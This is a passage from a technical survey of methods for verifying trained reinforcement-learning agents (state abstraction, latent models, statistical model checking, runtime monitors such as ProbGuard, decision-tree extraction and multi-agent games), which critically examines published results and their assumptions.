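For the inverted pendulum, computing time limited how finely the states could be divided. The agent pushes a pole left or right, or does nothing, to keep it near upright for six steps. Rectangles with a spread of 0.5 gave a bound of 0.057 both with and without merging. Bacci and Parker write that merging could reduce the runtime here, but their table gives 71 minutes with it and 69 without. Runs with other shapes or a smaller spread exceeded the three-hour limit, so an engineer who needed a bound of 0.05 would have had a verdict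 of "not shown safe" and no finer model to use.

The time limit also restricted how many steps ahead the program could check. The number of steps in each of the three tasks is typically the largest it could handle in three hours, so the bound of 0.031 for cruise control does not cover the eighth step.

### Dividing the starting region

In their earlier study, from 2020, Bacci and Parker did divide the starting region. Their method, MOSAIC, returns a separate bound for each part. They tested it on a pendulum and a cartpole (a pole balanced on a moving cart). They trained both agents with deep Q-learning and modelled faults in which an action executes twice, with probability 0.2.

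To find where in a box-shaped abstract state the network chooses a given action, the program adds an output to the network that is negative if the network chooses that action and positive otherwise. It then computes a range that must contain this output for every point in the box. If the whole range lies on one side of zero, the network either chooses the action everywhere in the box or nowhere in it. Otherwise, the program cuts the box in half and repeats the test on each half, until the pieces reach a minimum size.

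Over seven steps, the pendulum's first model had up to about 160,000 states. In part of the starting region, the upper bound on the probability of failure was exactly 0. From there, the pendulum cannot fail within seven steps whatever faults occur, even if all seven actions execute twice, which has a probability of 0.2⁷, or about 0.000013. Fifty rounds of refinement increased the model to about 225,000 states, lowered the bounds in many regions and showed that more regions were safe. The cartpole model had up to about 75,000 states, and large parts of its starting region had bounds close to 0. The pendulum task took roughly 50 minutes and the cartpole task roughly 30.

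Bacci's thesis compares MOSAIC with listing every individual state to three decimal places. The comparison stops after six steps because listing the states for longer runs took more than five hours.

A bound for each region can be more useful than one for the worst start. If a few starting positions have high bounds, an operator with only the worst-case bound could not clear the agent for any start. With MOSAIC's results, the operator could start the pendulum only from positions whose bounds meet the limit. The guarantee would then cover those runs for the seven steps, if the fault rate is right.

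### When smaller pieces do not help

In the cruise-control runs, the bound was always lower when the spread was smaller, but dividing states more finely can make a bound worse. Suppose a gust carries the patrol robot onto a dry stretch of path with probability 0.9 and an icy stretch with probability 0.1. If each stretch is one abstract state, the model contains exactly these two probabilities.

Now suppose the modeller cuts each stretch into ten pieces without knowing where within a stretch the robot will land. Each icy piece then gets an interval from 0 to 0.1, and each dry piece an interval from 0 to 0.9. The checker may assign a probability of 0.1 to each of the ten icy pieces, for a total of 1. The upper bound on the probability of landing on ice has risen from 0.1 to 1, although the modeller has only added detail.

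*Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) presents models that prevent this kind of error by also limiting the total probability of moving into a group of states. In the example, the modeller could add that the ten icy pieces have a total probability of 0.1, which would restore the old bound. The paper deals with noisy continuous systems in general and does not test several divisions on one trained agent.

For one way of building such models, *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* (2026) gives an example in which the upper and lower bounds on the probability of reaching a goal stay more than 0.9 apart, however finely the states are divided. An engineer whose bounds have stopped improving may therefore need a different kind of model rather than more computing time.

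### Coarsening what the network sees

Both of Bacci and Parker's methods merge states in the model. COOL-MC's feature abstraction and feature remapping instead coarsen only the information that reaches the network, leaving the environment's states unchanged. Gross and colleagues demonstrated feature abstraction and remapping in 2022 on a taxi that must complete two jobs without running out of fuel.

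Write a state as $(q,i)$, where $i$ is the fuel level and $q$ is everything else, and let $K$ be the group of fuel levels that contains $i$. For a policy $\pi$, feature abstraction allows the actions

$$\tau(q,i) = \{\pi(q,k) : k \in K\}.$$

Since $i$ is in $K$, the resulting MDP always allows the action that the original agent takes. The original agent is therefore one of the MDP's policies, so its probability of running out of fuel lies between the MDP's minimum and maximum.

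Feature remapping allows only the action $\pi(q,\mu(i))$, where $\mu(i)$ is the representative fuel level. It gives an exact probability for a different agent, one that reads the fuel level less precisely, and this probability may be higher or lower than the original agent's. If each representative value belongs to the group it represents, feature abstraction also allows the remapped agent's policy, so the minimum and maximum from feature abstraction bound both agents' probabilities.

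One of the trained taxis, when unmodified, ran out of fuel with probability 0 and completed both jobs with probability 1. Under feature abstraction, the minimum probability of running out must therefore be 0 for every grouping, and the maximum probability of completing the jobs must be 1. Only the maximum probability of running out and the minimum probability of completing the jobs remain to be computed. An example in *MC PIA*, the tool's online documentation, groups levels 4 to 10 and requests the minimum and maximum separately. Gross and colleagues plotted such ranges for several groupings and found that they narrowed as the group shrank. This fits the definition, because a group contained in a larger one cannot allow any action that the larger one excludes.

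The 2026 study of bridge maintenance provides newer measurements of remapping. Gross kept the trained network and the environment fixed, changed what the network saw, and rebuilt the chain each time:

| What the network sees | Event | Original agent | Remapped agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge 1's condition in three levels instead of ten | a bridge fails | 0.03547 | 0.03542 |
| Always one of the last four years | a bridge fails | 0.0355 | 0.07535 |
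| Always the first year of the budget cycle | the budget runs out | 1.17 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.43 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Always the third year of the budget cycle | the budget runs out | 1.17 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.89 × 10⁻⁶ |

Some of the remapped probabilities are higher than the original ones and some are lower, so they do not bound the original agent's probabilities. With a failure limit of 0.05, the original agent passes, while the agent that always sees one of the last four years fails. A reader who treated the second verdict as a stricter check of the original agent would wrongly reject that agent.

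Remapping is more useful for finding out what an agent relies on. Gross takes the rise to 0.07535 as evidence that the agent has learned to neglect the bridges near the end of the 20 years, when the consequences would fall outside the period that earns reward. The rise could also occur because remapping gives the network combinations of inputs that were rare in training, such as a late year with every bridge in the condition it would have in an early year. Gross adds that "other budget cycles are the same as baseline". If this means that remapping to earlier years left the result unchanged, it supports his explanation, since those remappings would also create unusual combinations.

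The almost unchanged figure for bridge 1 suggests that inspectors could rate that bridge on a three-level scale without making this agent less safe. Gross suggests that a scale of three to five levels would also allow a much smaller model, but the experiment does not support this. It coarsened the network's input for only one of the three bridges, while the model still tracked all ten conditions of each. A smaller model would have to merge conditions that deteriorate at different rates, which could change the computed failure probability even if the agent took the same actions.

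## Models learned from an agent's runs

Most of the models so far start from a written description of the environment, but many agents work in environments that have none. With a household robot in a simulator or a real kitchen, for example, an engineer can only run the robot and record what happens. The engineer can derive a model's states and probabilities from the records, but the verdict then also depends on which events the records happen to contain and how the engineer groups them.

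### Counting failures directly

Recorded runs can give a failure probability without any Markov model. The engineer runs the agent many times in its simulator and counts the runs that fail. Statistical model checking combines this counting with a calculation of its accuracy. If the runs are independent, the observed share of failures lies within $\varepsilon$ of the true probability, with confidence of at least $1-\delta$, once the number of runs $n$ satisfies

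$$n \geq \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

Estimating a probability to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes 18,445 runs. Showing with the same confidence that the failure probability is at most 0.01 takes only 299 runs if none of them fails.

Klauck (2022), in *On the Connection of Probabilistic Model Checking, Planning, and Learning*, applies statistical model checking to neural networks and calls the method deep statistical model checking. The environment is an MDP, the trained network picks the actions, and the model checker samples runs instead of listing every state. Klauck tested the method on Racetrack, a simplified driving task, and mapped how the probabilities of crashing and of reaching the goal vary across the track.

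Counting failures directly in fresh runs uses the real network and merges no states, so its only errors come from chance and from differences between the simulator and the real world. This makes it a good check on learned models. If a model gives a failure probability of 0.03, about 3% of those runs should fail.

A learned model can still be useful. Sampling takes many runs when failures are rare or when the engineer wants separate results for many starting states. A monitor running alongside an agent also has to report the failure probability from the current state within a fraction of a second, too little time for thousands of runs. A Markov chain can provide this probability for all its states at once.

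### Latent models and their error bound

A latent model is a small MDP that a neural network learns from runs in a larger, unknown environment. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) starts from a trained agent and an environment with continuous states. An encoder $\phi$ turns each state into a short string of bits, and all states with the same string become one abstract state, so nine bits give 512 abstract states. Some bits copy the state's labels, such as "unsafe", and a network computes the rest. Because the labels are copied, the encoder never merges a safe state with an unsafe one.

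Training also produces transition probabilities $\bar P$ and rewards for the abstract states, along with a distilled policy that imitates the original agent but takes only the bit string as input. The distilled policy can run in the model or, with the encoder supplying the bit string, in the real environment.

To measure the model's quality, the engineer runs the distilled policy in the real environment and compares each step with the model. The reward loss is the average difference between the real reward and the model's. The transition loss is

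$$L_P = \mathbb{E}_{s,a}\left[\, d\big(\phi P(\cdot \mid s,a),\ \bar P(\cdot \mid \phi(s),a)\big)\right],$$

where $\phi P$ is the real distribution of the next bit string and $d$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. The average covers the states and actions that the distilled policy meets in the long run.

A small loss at each step limits the error over a whole run. Let the value of a state be its discounted failure probability, in which a failure after $t$ steps counts only $\gamma^t$, and let $D$ be the average difference between the values in the environment and in the model. Two errors can arise in one step. The model may give the wrong probabilities for the next state, which changes the value by at most $L_P$ on average because all values lie between 0 and 1. The value of the next state may itself be wrong, by $D$ on average.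 Both errors are one step away and so count $\gamma$ times:

$$D \leq \gamma(L_P + D), \quad\text{which gives}\quad D \leq \frac{\gamma L_P}{1-\gamma}.$$

This argument relies on two of the paper's assumptions. The average error is the same before and after a step only if the agent keeps returning to all the relevant states, so that the long-run share of time it spends in each stays constant. Tasks that restart after every episode meet this condition. States must also have the same labels in the model as in the environment, so that a failure in the environment is also a failure in the model.

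The discount factor largely determines how useful the bound is. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound multiplies the transition loss by 99, so guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 requires a loss of about 0.0001. Lowering $\gamma$ to 0.9 reduces the multiplier to nine, but a failure after 100 steps then adds less than 0.00003 to the value. A designer who lowers $\gamma$ to tighten the bound therefore loses information about later failures.

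The bound is also an average, so the error can be much larger in states the agent rarely visits. For two states with the same bit string, the limit on the difference between their values is inversely proportional to how often the agent visits them. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a delivery robot that has trained mostly in a warehouse's main corridor. The robot finds a shortcut that its model predicts is safe, but the model's training data doesn't include the forklifts there.

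### Measured losses in five control tasks

In the 2021 experiments on five standard control tasks, the transition loss mostly ended between 0.2 and 0.6. Training was also delicate. In one CartPole run, the encoder ended up using only two bit strings for all states.

Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, changed the training to reduce the losses directly, and obtained distilled policies up to ten times faster. They also stopped treating the bits of the next state as independent. In their example, an agent moves to a goal with probability 0.5 and otherwise to one of two unsafe states. With independent bits, the model would assign probability 0.25 to the agent being in a state that is both goal and unsafe, although no such state exists.

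The table shows the policies selected for verification, with $\gamma = 0.99$. The bound in the fourth column is 99 times the transition loss.

| Task | Abstract states | Transition loss | Bound on the error in failure probability | Gap in return | Failure probability in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.400 | 39.6 | 3.71 | 0.032 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0.382 | 37.8 | 2.84 | 0 |
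| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.649 | 64.3 | 2.22 | 0.002 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.131 | 13.0 | 0.04 | 0.070 |
| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.540 | 53.4 | 4.33 | 0.035 |

In CartPole and LunarLander, failure means reaching an unsafe position or angle. In Pendulum, it means failing to reach and stay in a safe region, and in the others, it means not reaching the goal. The failure probabilities are discounted. A probability can't be wrong by more than 1, so none of the five bounds rules anything out. For example, the model of MountainCar gives a failure probability of 0, but the bound allows the real probability to be 1.

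The models may be much better than these bounds suggest, because the measured loss overstates the true loss. Suppose an abstract state leads to two others with probability 0.5 each, and the model has learned exactly those probabilities. The true loss is 0, but the estimate is 0.5, because it averages one minus the probability the model assigned to the state that came next.

The gap in return compares the average discounted reward in the environment with the value computed in the model. It is direct evidence of the model's quality, and it is smallest for LunarLander, which also has the lowest transition loss. But it only measures reward, and Delgrange and colleagues give no simulated failure rates to compare with the last column.

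Sampling error adds to the problem. In the 2021 paper, Delgrange and colleagues estimate the losses to within 0.01 with 99.5% confidence, which takes about 33,400 steps. The bound multiplies this error by 99 when $\gamma$ is 0.99, so it would be 0.99 even if the measured loss were zero. Reducing the error's contribution to 0.01 would take about 330 million steps. If an episode lasts 200 steps, 33,400 steps make 167 episodes. If none of them failed, counting failures directly would show with the same confidence that the distilled policy fails in at most 3.1% of episodes.

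Any guarantee from a latent model covers the distilled policy, not the agent it imitates. The distilled policies came close to the original agents' returns and sometimes exceeded them, but two policies with similar returns can fail at different rates. To use the guarantee, the engineer has to deploy the distilled policy with its encoder. Delgrange's 2026 paper calls current estimates of abstraction error conservative and often static. Static estimates assume fixed data or a fully explored environment, but a learning agent keeps changing which states it visits.

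### Chains counted from recorded transitions

A simpler approach is to group the states first and then count how often the agent moves from one group to another. Topin and Veloso (2019) do this in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* to summarise a trained agent for a human reader. Their program first groups states by the action the agent takes. It then splits each group on the yes-or-no feature that matters most for the agent's learned value, and stops when no feature's importance exceeds a chosen threshold.

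The result is an averaged model, with the weaknesses shown in the example of the two planks. Its weights can also be wrong, because the program can reuse transitions from training. It discards those where the current agent would act differently, but the rest still reflect where earlier versions of the agent went rather than where the current one goes.

Topin and Veloso state their assumption that the merged states form a Markov chain, and they test it. In their test environment, the agent manufactures an item that requires other items, some of which it may lose along the way. With 15 items there are 32,768 states. They used the chain to predict which actions the agent would take several steps ahead and compared the predictions with the true distribution. The predictions were consistently correct when the environment was deterministic, but when it was random, their accuracy fell steadily as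 the number of steps grew. Topin and Veloso consider the assumption reasonable because the decline was gradual. However, a requirement covering 100 steps is more demanding than a forecast a few steps ahead, and they tested predictions of actions rather than failures.

### Describing an agent by yes-or-no questions

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) counts transitions to monitor agents as they run, including agents driven by language models. An expert chooses a set of predicates, which are yes-or-no questions about the current situation. Suppose a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The predicates are whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether its absence has reached the time limit. Each possible combination of answers is an abstract state. In an example from the paper, 31 of the 184 recorded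 transitions from "stove off, robot in the kitchen" lead to the stove being on, so the estimated probability of this transition is about 0.17.

Unlike the checks of language-model policies described earlier, this needs no access to the language model's word probabilities and no fixed seed. But the state leaves out the conversation so far, so two runs that give the same three answers count as being in the same state even if the robot has just received an urgent request in one of them.

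Thirty runs may contain no example of a dangerous move that is nevertheless possible. Plain counting would give it a probability of 0. ProbGuard therefore adds one imaginary observation to every move that the expert has not ruled out:

$$\hat P(s_j \mid s_i) = \frac{n_{ij}+1}{n_i+k_i},$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of recorded moves from $s_i$ to $s_j$, $n_i$ is the number of all recorded moves from $s_i$, and $k_i$ is the number of moves from $s_i$ that the expert allows. This is called Laplace smoothing.

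Smoothing alone can change the verdict. Suppose the patrol robot completes 30 runs of 100 steps without a fall. Plain counting gives a fall probability of 0, which meets the limit of 0.01. Smoothing gives a probability of 1/3,002 per step, or 0.033 over 100 steps, which exceeds the limit. With smoothing, the robot would need about 100 runs without a fall to meet the limit.

Smoothing also adds transitions to the chain, which matters even more when the requirement has no step limit. ProbGuard's standard requirement is that the agent never reaches an unsafe state. If every state in the smoothed chain can lead to an unsafe one and there is no safe final state, the probability of staying safe is 0, whatever happened in the runs.

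### What the sampling guarantee covers

ProbGuard records runs until its computed probability of staying safe is within $\varepsilon$ of the true probability with confidence $1-\delta$. The required number of runs grows with the square of a conditioning number, which measures how much the computation can amplify small errors in the transition probabilities.

For an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 and 95% confidence, Wang and colleagues calculate that household tasks need between 530 and 100,000 runs. In driving, the car stays in the same abstract state between moments with a probability above 0.999, which raises the conditioning number to between 10 million and 100 million and makes the rule impractical. For driving they drop the smoothing, and between 185 and 1,016 runs are then enough. However, the guarantee then covers only the requirement being monitored, and it assumes that moves never seen in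 the runs are impossible. Their experiments use 30 runs per task or scenario, so none of the chains has the guarantee.

Even with enough runs, the guarantee would depend on its proof's assumption that a Markov chain over the abstract states governs the agent. If this is false, more runs only make the estimates for the wrong model more precise. In the two-plank example, if the robot used each entrance half the time, the estimated fall probability for the merged plank would be close to 0.5, and a million runs would bring it even closer.

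The same error can occur with time limits. An example rule in *ProbGuard* requires a car to start moving within 10 seconds of a light turning green if nothing is in the way. The system records a state every tenth of a second, so the limit is 100 steps. Suppose one car always waits 8 seconds and another always waits 12, and each waits in a single abstract state. The first car leaves this state once in 80 recorded steps, so in its chain the probability of starting is 1/80 at each step, however long the car has already waited. For the second car, the probability is 1/120.

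| Car | True probability of breaking the rule | Probability in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Always waits 8 seconds | 0 | $(79/80)^{100} = 0.28$ |
| Always waits 12 seconds | 1 | $(119/120)^{100} = 0.43$ |

The chain would wrongly fail the first car with a limit of 0.1, and would wrongly pass the second, which breaks the rule every time, with a limit of 0.5. These verdicts would be wrong even though every transition frequency in both chains is exactly right. ProbGuard adds a countdown to the deadline, but this doesn't help because the car's probability of starting still doesn't depend on the countdown.

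Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a coarse set of predicates can break the Markov assumption and that their guarantee does not cover this case. They report no experiment comparing different sets of predicates. An engineer could do a basic check with the recorded runs by grouping the visits to a state by the previous state, or by the time already spent there. A Markov chain has no memory, so the frequencies of the next moves should agree across groups. Grouping by time would show that the first car never starts during the first seven seconds, and adding the waiting time to the state would restore the Markov property.

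### Results in driving and household tasks

Wang and colleagues tested the driving monitor on Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. In seven scenarios, the car breaks a traffic law or crashes. The monitor raises an alarm when the chain's probability of staying safe drops below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, it warned before every violation, between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead, and raised no false alarms in safe runs from six other scenarios. At 0.5, the false alarm rate was 75%. At 0.7, the earliest warning came 38.66 seconds ahead, but the monitor raised an alarm in every safe scenario.

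These figures show that the chain's probabilities can support useful warnings, but they don't establish that the probabilities are correct. In a left-turn scenario, the chain assigns a slow car a collision risk of 47% when the way is clear and 57% when another vehicle has priority. Wang and colleagues describe such explanations as "well-calibrated", but they do not report how often cars in those two states crashed.

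The household agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024. The monitor either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt so it could reconsider. For comparison, the last column gives the share of unsafe runs that would remain if someone halted enough runs at random to leave the same share of tasks completed.

| Monitor | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks | Unsafe runs with random halting |
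|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% | |
| Stops below 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% | 33.5% |
| Stops below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 28.1% |
| Stops below 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% | 13.9% |
| Stops below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 7.1% |
| Warns below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% | |

The monitor does better than random halting at every threshold, so the chain contains information about which situations are dangerous. However, the monitor would do equally well if all the chain's failure probabilities were half as large and the thresholds were adjusted to match. The results therefore support the chain's ranking of states more than its probability estimates, but a verdict such as "at most 0.01" depends on those estimates.

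The warnings reduced unsafe runs by about 65% while preserving most of the completed tasks. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* cites this reduction as the result of one household study and notes that runtime monitoring guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. Wang and colleagues recorded the runs in advance and did not update the chain, so it describes the agent without warnings and could not have predicted the 14.1% figure. An agent that changes its plan after reading a warning behaves differently, and checking it would require new runs.

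### Checking a simpler policy in place of the network

An engineer can learn a simpler version of the agent itself instead of a model of its surroundings. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) train a decision tree, which picks an action by applying a series of simple tests to the state. Their method, VIPER, runs the agent's neural network, records its actions and trains a tree on these records. It then runs the tree, records what the network would have done in the states the tree reached, and trains again on all the records. VIPER gives more weight to states where a wrong action would lose a lot of reward.

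Bastani and colleagues prove that a general version of this method yields a policy whose expected cost is close to the network's if the training error is small. The two policies may still choose different actions in some states. The theorem also requires a type of training procedure that does not exist for decision trees, so VIPER is a heuristic when it trains trees.

The trees are much easier to verify. In a toy version of the video game Pong, the player moves a paddle to keep a ball from reaching the bottom of the screen. Bastani and colleagues expressed the game and the tree as linear formulas, and a solver searched for a start in the upper half of the screen from which the ball does not come back up within 40 steps. The tree had earned a perfect score in play, but the solver found a start from which it loses. When the paddle was made slightly longer, the solver proved that the tree never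 loses. Their correctness check for balancing a pole on a cart covers only the first ten steps and uses a linear approximation of the physics.

If the tree controls the deployed system, these results apply to it as far as the environment model is right. If the network stays in control, the proof guarantees nothing about the system, because the network may act differently from the tree in a critical state. Even a low rate of disagreement can affect most runs. In the 2026 study of communicating agents, the trees disagreed with the networks about 2% of the time. If such disagreements occurred independently at each step, about 87% of 100-step runs would contain at least one.

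An engineer can measure the difference by running the network and comparing its action with the tree's at every step. If the actions differ at least once in a share $q$ of all runs, the failure probabilities of the network and the tree differ by at most $q$, by the same coupling argument as for greedy and sampled actions. But the engineer could also estimate the network's failure probability directly from these runs, without the tree.

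A counterexample is easier to transfer from the tree to the network than a proof. When the solver finds a starting position from which the tree loses, the engineer can run the network from the same position and see whether it loses too.

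## Case studies in which other agents are modelled, fixed or left out

A trained agent often shares its environment with people, vehicles or other trained agents. The modeller can leave such an actor out, fix its behaviour as a single learned or measured policy, limit it to a range of behaviours, or assume it behaves in the worst possible way. This choice can change the verdict on the same trained agent.

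### Four answers at one junction

Suppose a self-driving car reaches a junction at the same moment as another car, and its policy is always to go. The cars collide unless the other driver yields. The owner requires the probability of a collision to be at most 0.1.

| Treatment of the other driver | Collision probability | Verdict (limit 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 0 | pass |
| Yields with probability 0.95 | 0.05 | pass |
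| Yields with a probability between 0.8 and 0.99 | up to 0.2 | not shown safe |
| Unconstrained | up to 1 | not shown safe |

A pass is sound if the model allows what the other driver really does. Let $B$ be the set of behaviours that the model allows, and let $F(b)$ be the probability of a collision when the other driver behaves as $b$. The checker compares the limit with the largest $F(b)$ in $B$. If the real behaviour $b^*$ belongs to $B$, then

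$$F(b^*) \leq \max_{b \in B} F(b),$$

so whenever the model meets the limit, the real car does too.

If $b^*$ lies outside $B$, some requirement will pass wrongly. Suppose the model allows yielding probabilities from 0.8 to 0.99, and real drivers yield with probability $y$. If $y$ is below 0.8, the real collision probability is above 0.2, so a requirement that limits it to 0.2 would pass wrongly. If $y$ is above 0.99, collision verdicts stay correct, because real drivers yield more often than the modelled ones. But a requirement that the other driver stops with probability at most 0.99 would pass wrongly. The model is therefore sound for every requirement only if $y$ lies within the range. Fixing the probability at 0.95 reduces the range to one value, which has to be exactly right. For collisions, leaving the other car out is equivalent to assuming that it always yields. The unconstrained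 model covers every possible $y$.

More data can turn the third verdict into a pass. If 95 of 100 observed drivers yielded, the 95% confidence interval for the share who do not yield is 1.6% to 11.3%, which is too wide to show whether the car meets the limit. If 190 of 200 yielded, the interval is 2.4% to 9.0%, and the car meets the limit at that level of confidence. This assumes that the observed drivers resemble the ones the car will meet, and that people treat a driverless car as they treat each other.

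A car that waits until the other has gone never collides under any of the four treatments, even when the other driver is unconstrained. However, if the other driver also waits forever, the car never crosses, so its worst-case probability of crossing is 0.

### Other agents as players

Once the trained agent's policy is fixed, an unconstrained driver is the only one with choices left. The model is then an ordinary MDP, and the checker looks for the highest collision probability. The modeller needs a stochastic game only if the agent's own choices are open as well, for instance to compute a safe policy for it. If $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $\sigma$ the other player's, the checker computes

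$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\sigma} P_{\pi,\sigma}(\text{safe}).$$

Like the maximum for an MDP, this value describes the best possible policy, which may not be the trained agent's.

The order of moves matters in a game. Suppose a robot and a person meet head-on in a corridor and bump into each other if both step to the same side. If the person sees the robot's step before moving, the worst-case probability of a bump is 1. If the robot sees the person's step first, it can always avoid them, so the probability is 0. If both move at once and the robot chooses its side by tossing a fair coin, the worst-case probability is 0.5.

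The choice between greedy and sampled actions also matters in the corridor. A worst-case person knows the robot's policy but not the result of its next random draw. If the robot's network puts probability 0.7 on stepping left, the worst-case probability is 1 in the greedy model and 0.7 in the sampled model.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) uses stochastic games to build shields, which block an agent's riskier actions. In one of the paper's grids, an adversary follows a fixed patrol route, but the paper's tool, TempestPy, models it as a player that tries to catch the agent. This player could choose to follow the patrol route, so the shield's guarantee also covers the real adversary. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach its goal and kept avoiding the adversary, while an unshielded agent kept getting caught throughout training. The worst-case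 model was therefore still useful here, despite its pessimism. TempestPy lists every state individually, which limits it to small environments.

Another option is to assume that each agent sensibly pursues its own aims. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing its policy alone. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) computes equilibria for agents that move simultaneously in an environment whose transition probabilities are known only to within an interval. In one test, two robots cross a 12-by-12 grid, and the value of the game is the sum of their probabilities of reaching their goals in time without crashing. The value is 0.49 with exact transition probabilities and falls to 0.40 when each probability may be off by 0.01, so a requirement that the value be at least 0.45 would be met only in the exact model.

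The intervals also raised the computing time from about 9 seconds to 48 minutes, whereas in games between two players with directly opposed aims they at most doubled it. The intervals cover uncertainty about the environment, but the other robot is still assumed to follow its equilibrium policy, and an equilibrium doesn't protect against a partner that plays differently.

Players in these games also see the whole state, which real agents rarely do. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (Berthon, Katoen and colleagues, 2026) analyses how hard verification becomes when agents see only part of the state and face both opponents and uncertain transitions. It focuses on strategies with limited memory.

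### A robot among people

*Model Checking For Safe Navigation Among Humans* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2018) uses a stochastic game to plan a robot's movements around a pedestrian. Learned Q-values describe the pedestrian, and the model checker computes the robot's policy.

The person walks along a sidewalk, trying to follow the path, avoid obstacles and pick up litter. Earlier researchers had studied people doing these tasks in a virtual environment and inferred a Q-table and an importance weight for each goal. Each Q-table scores a step left, straight ahead or right, based on the distance and angle of the nearest object relevant to that goal. Junges and colleagues add up the weighted scores and use softmax to turn the sums into probabilities.

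The tables do not determine which obstacle the person reacts to when two are equally near. This happens often on a grid, so Junges and colleagues leave the choice open, which makes the model of the person an MDP.

An example in an earlier version of the work, Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2016), in *Probabilistic Model Checking for Complex Cognitive Tasks*, makes it possible to calculate how much this matters. One obstacle is ahead and slightly to the right, and another, equally far away, is further round to the left. If the person reacts to the right-hand obstacle, the combined scores for left, straight and right are 0.54, 0.66 and 0.30. If she reacts to the left-hand one, they are 0.53, 0.94 and 0.43. Softmax turns these scores into the following probabilities of walking straight on:

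| Temperature | Reacting to the right-hand obstacle | Reacting to the left-hand obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.39 |

At a temperature of 2, the person chooses almost evenly among the three steps, so it hardly matters which obstacle she notices.

Junges and colleagues found the same pattern over whole walks. They placed the person on a 20-by-20 grid with two obstacles, two pieces of litter and seven waypoints, and made following the waypoints her only task. They computed the minimum and maximum probability of reaching the far side at temperatures from 0.1 to 2. At low temperatures, the person usually arrived without leaving the grid, but the probability of arriving dropped quickly as the temperature rose. The gap between the minimum and the maximum was significant unless the temperature was too high.

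Changing only the temperature can therefore change the verdict on any requirement that refers to the person's arrival. At lower temperatures, the verdict can also depend on how the modeller settles the unclear cases.

The checks also revealed a flaw in the model of the person. Crossing the grid in a straight line takes about 20 steps, but most walks took more than 30, even at a temperature of 0.05. Junges and colleagues explain that the model rewards the person for visiting waypoints but does not penalise detours, so she walks in wavy lines.

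They then added a robot that can turn 90 degrees on the spot or move forward. On an 8-by-8 grid, they asked how likely the robot could be to reach the other side without crashing into the person, within 10 steps and within 30. One strategy has a 92% chance of success within 10 steps and 93% within 30. Another has a 90% chance within 10 steps but reaches 99% within 30 because it takes more time to evade the person. Only the first strategy meets a requirement of at least 91% within 10 steps, and only the second meets a requirement of at least 95% within 30.

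These figures depend on how the person responds to the robot. Junges and colleagues describe two assumptions, one in which she ignores the robot and one in which she avoids it as she would a stationary obstacle. They explain in the 2016 version that they had no suitable data on how people avoid a moving robot. They do not compare results under the two assumptions or state which one they used for the 92% and 99%. Such a comparison would show how much the robot's safety depends on her avoiding it.

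Neither assumption is a worst case. A person who ignores the robot never steps towards it, whereas real people sometimes dodge to the same side as the robot. If they do so more often than the model allows, the real probability of a crash could be higher than the computed one.

### Settling the unclear cases

The percentages also come from a simplified model. In the full game, one player is the robot and the other settles the unclear cases in the person's behaviour. To analyse larger examples, Junges and colleagues settle these cases with a fixed rule that the person reacts to whichever of the equally near objects is closest to her line of sight, or to the one on her left if there is still a tie. In the example above, she always reacts to the right-hand obstacle. Only the robot then has real choices, so the game becomes an MDP, which is less precise but easier to analyse.

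The 2016 version also tried a more optimistic simplification, in which the robot's side settles the unclear cases. For any fixed policy of the robot, the rule is one way of settling them, so its result lies between the worst and the best. This remains true when the robot picks its best policy in each model:

$$\text{game} \leq \text{fixed rule} \leq \text{robot's side decides}.$$

The 99% is therefore an upper limit on what the robot could guarantee in the full game within 30 steps. If the full game's value were 94%, a requirement of at least 95% would be met under the rule but not in the full game. Junges and colleagues do not report the game's value for this example.

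The full game was simplified because of its size. On an 11-by-11 grid with seven objects, the model of the person alone has about 94,000 states. Each state of the full game also includes the robot's square, its direction and whose turn it is, which raises the number to 74 million. The largest game in the study, on a 16-by-16 grid with 11 objects, has 3.1 billion states.

PRISM-games, the version of PRISM for stochastic games, could handle these models in two ways. A compact representation took under 30 seconds to build, but checking the 74-million-state game took 70 hours, and this method could not return the robot's strategy. Listing the states individually made checking faster and returned a strategy, but the listing itself took up to 200 hours for the same game. Reduction techniques such as bisimulation barely helped, because the learned behaviour contains so many different probabilities.

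Junges and colleagues also doubt parts of their model of the person. It does not account for the edge of the grid, so the simulated person often walks off it. They consider a single softmax without memory a rough estimate of how people vary, and they think the model probably contradicts some observations of real walkers. The robot's percentages therefore hold for this simulated person, and the study includes no trial with real people.

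### Trained teams fixed into one chain

If every agent in the environment is trained, the modeller can fix all their policies at once. Gross, Schmidl and colleagues (2023) did this in *Model Checking for Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Reactive Defense Methods* for teams that share a reward and act simultaneously. In each state, their program gives every agent its own observation, collects the chosen actions and treats them as a single joint action. This produces an induced chain for the whole team.

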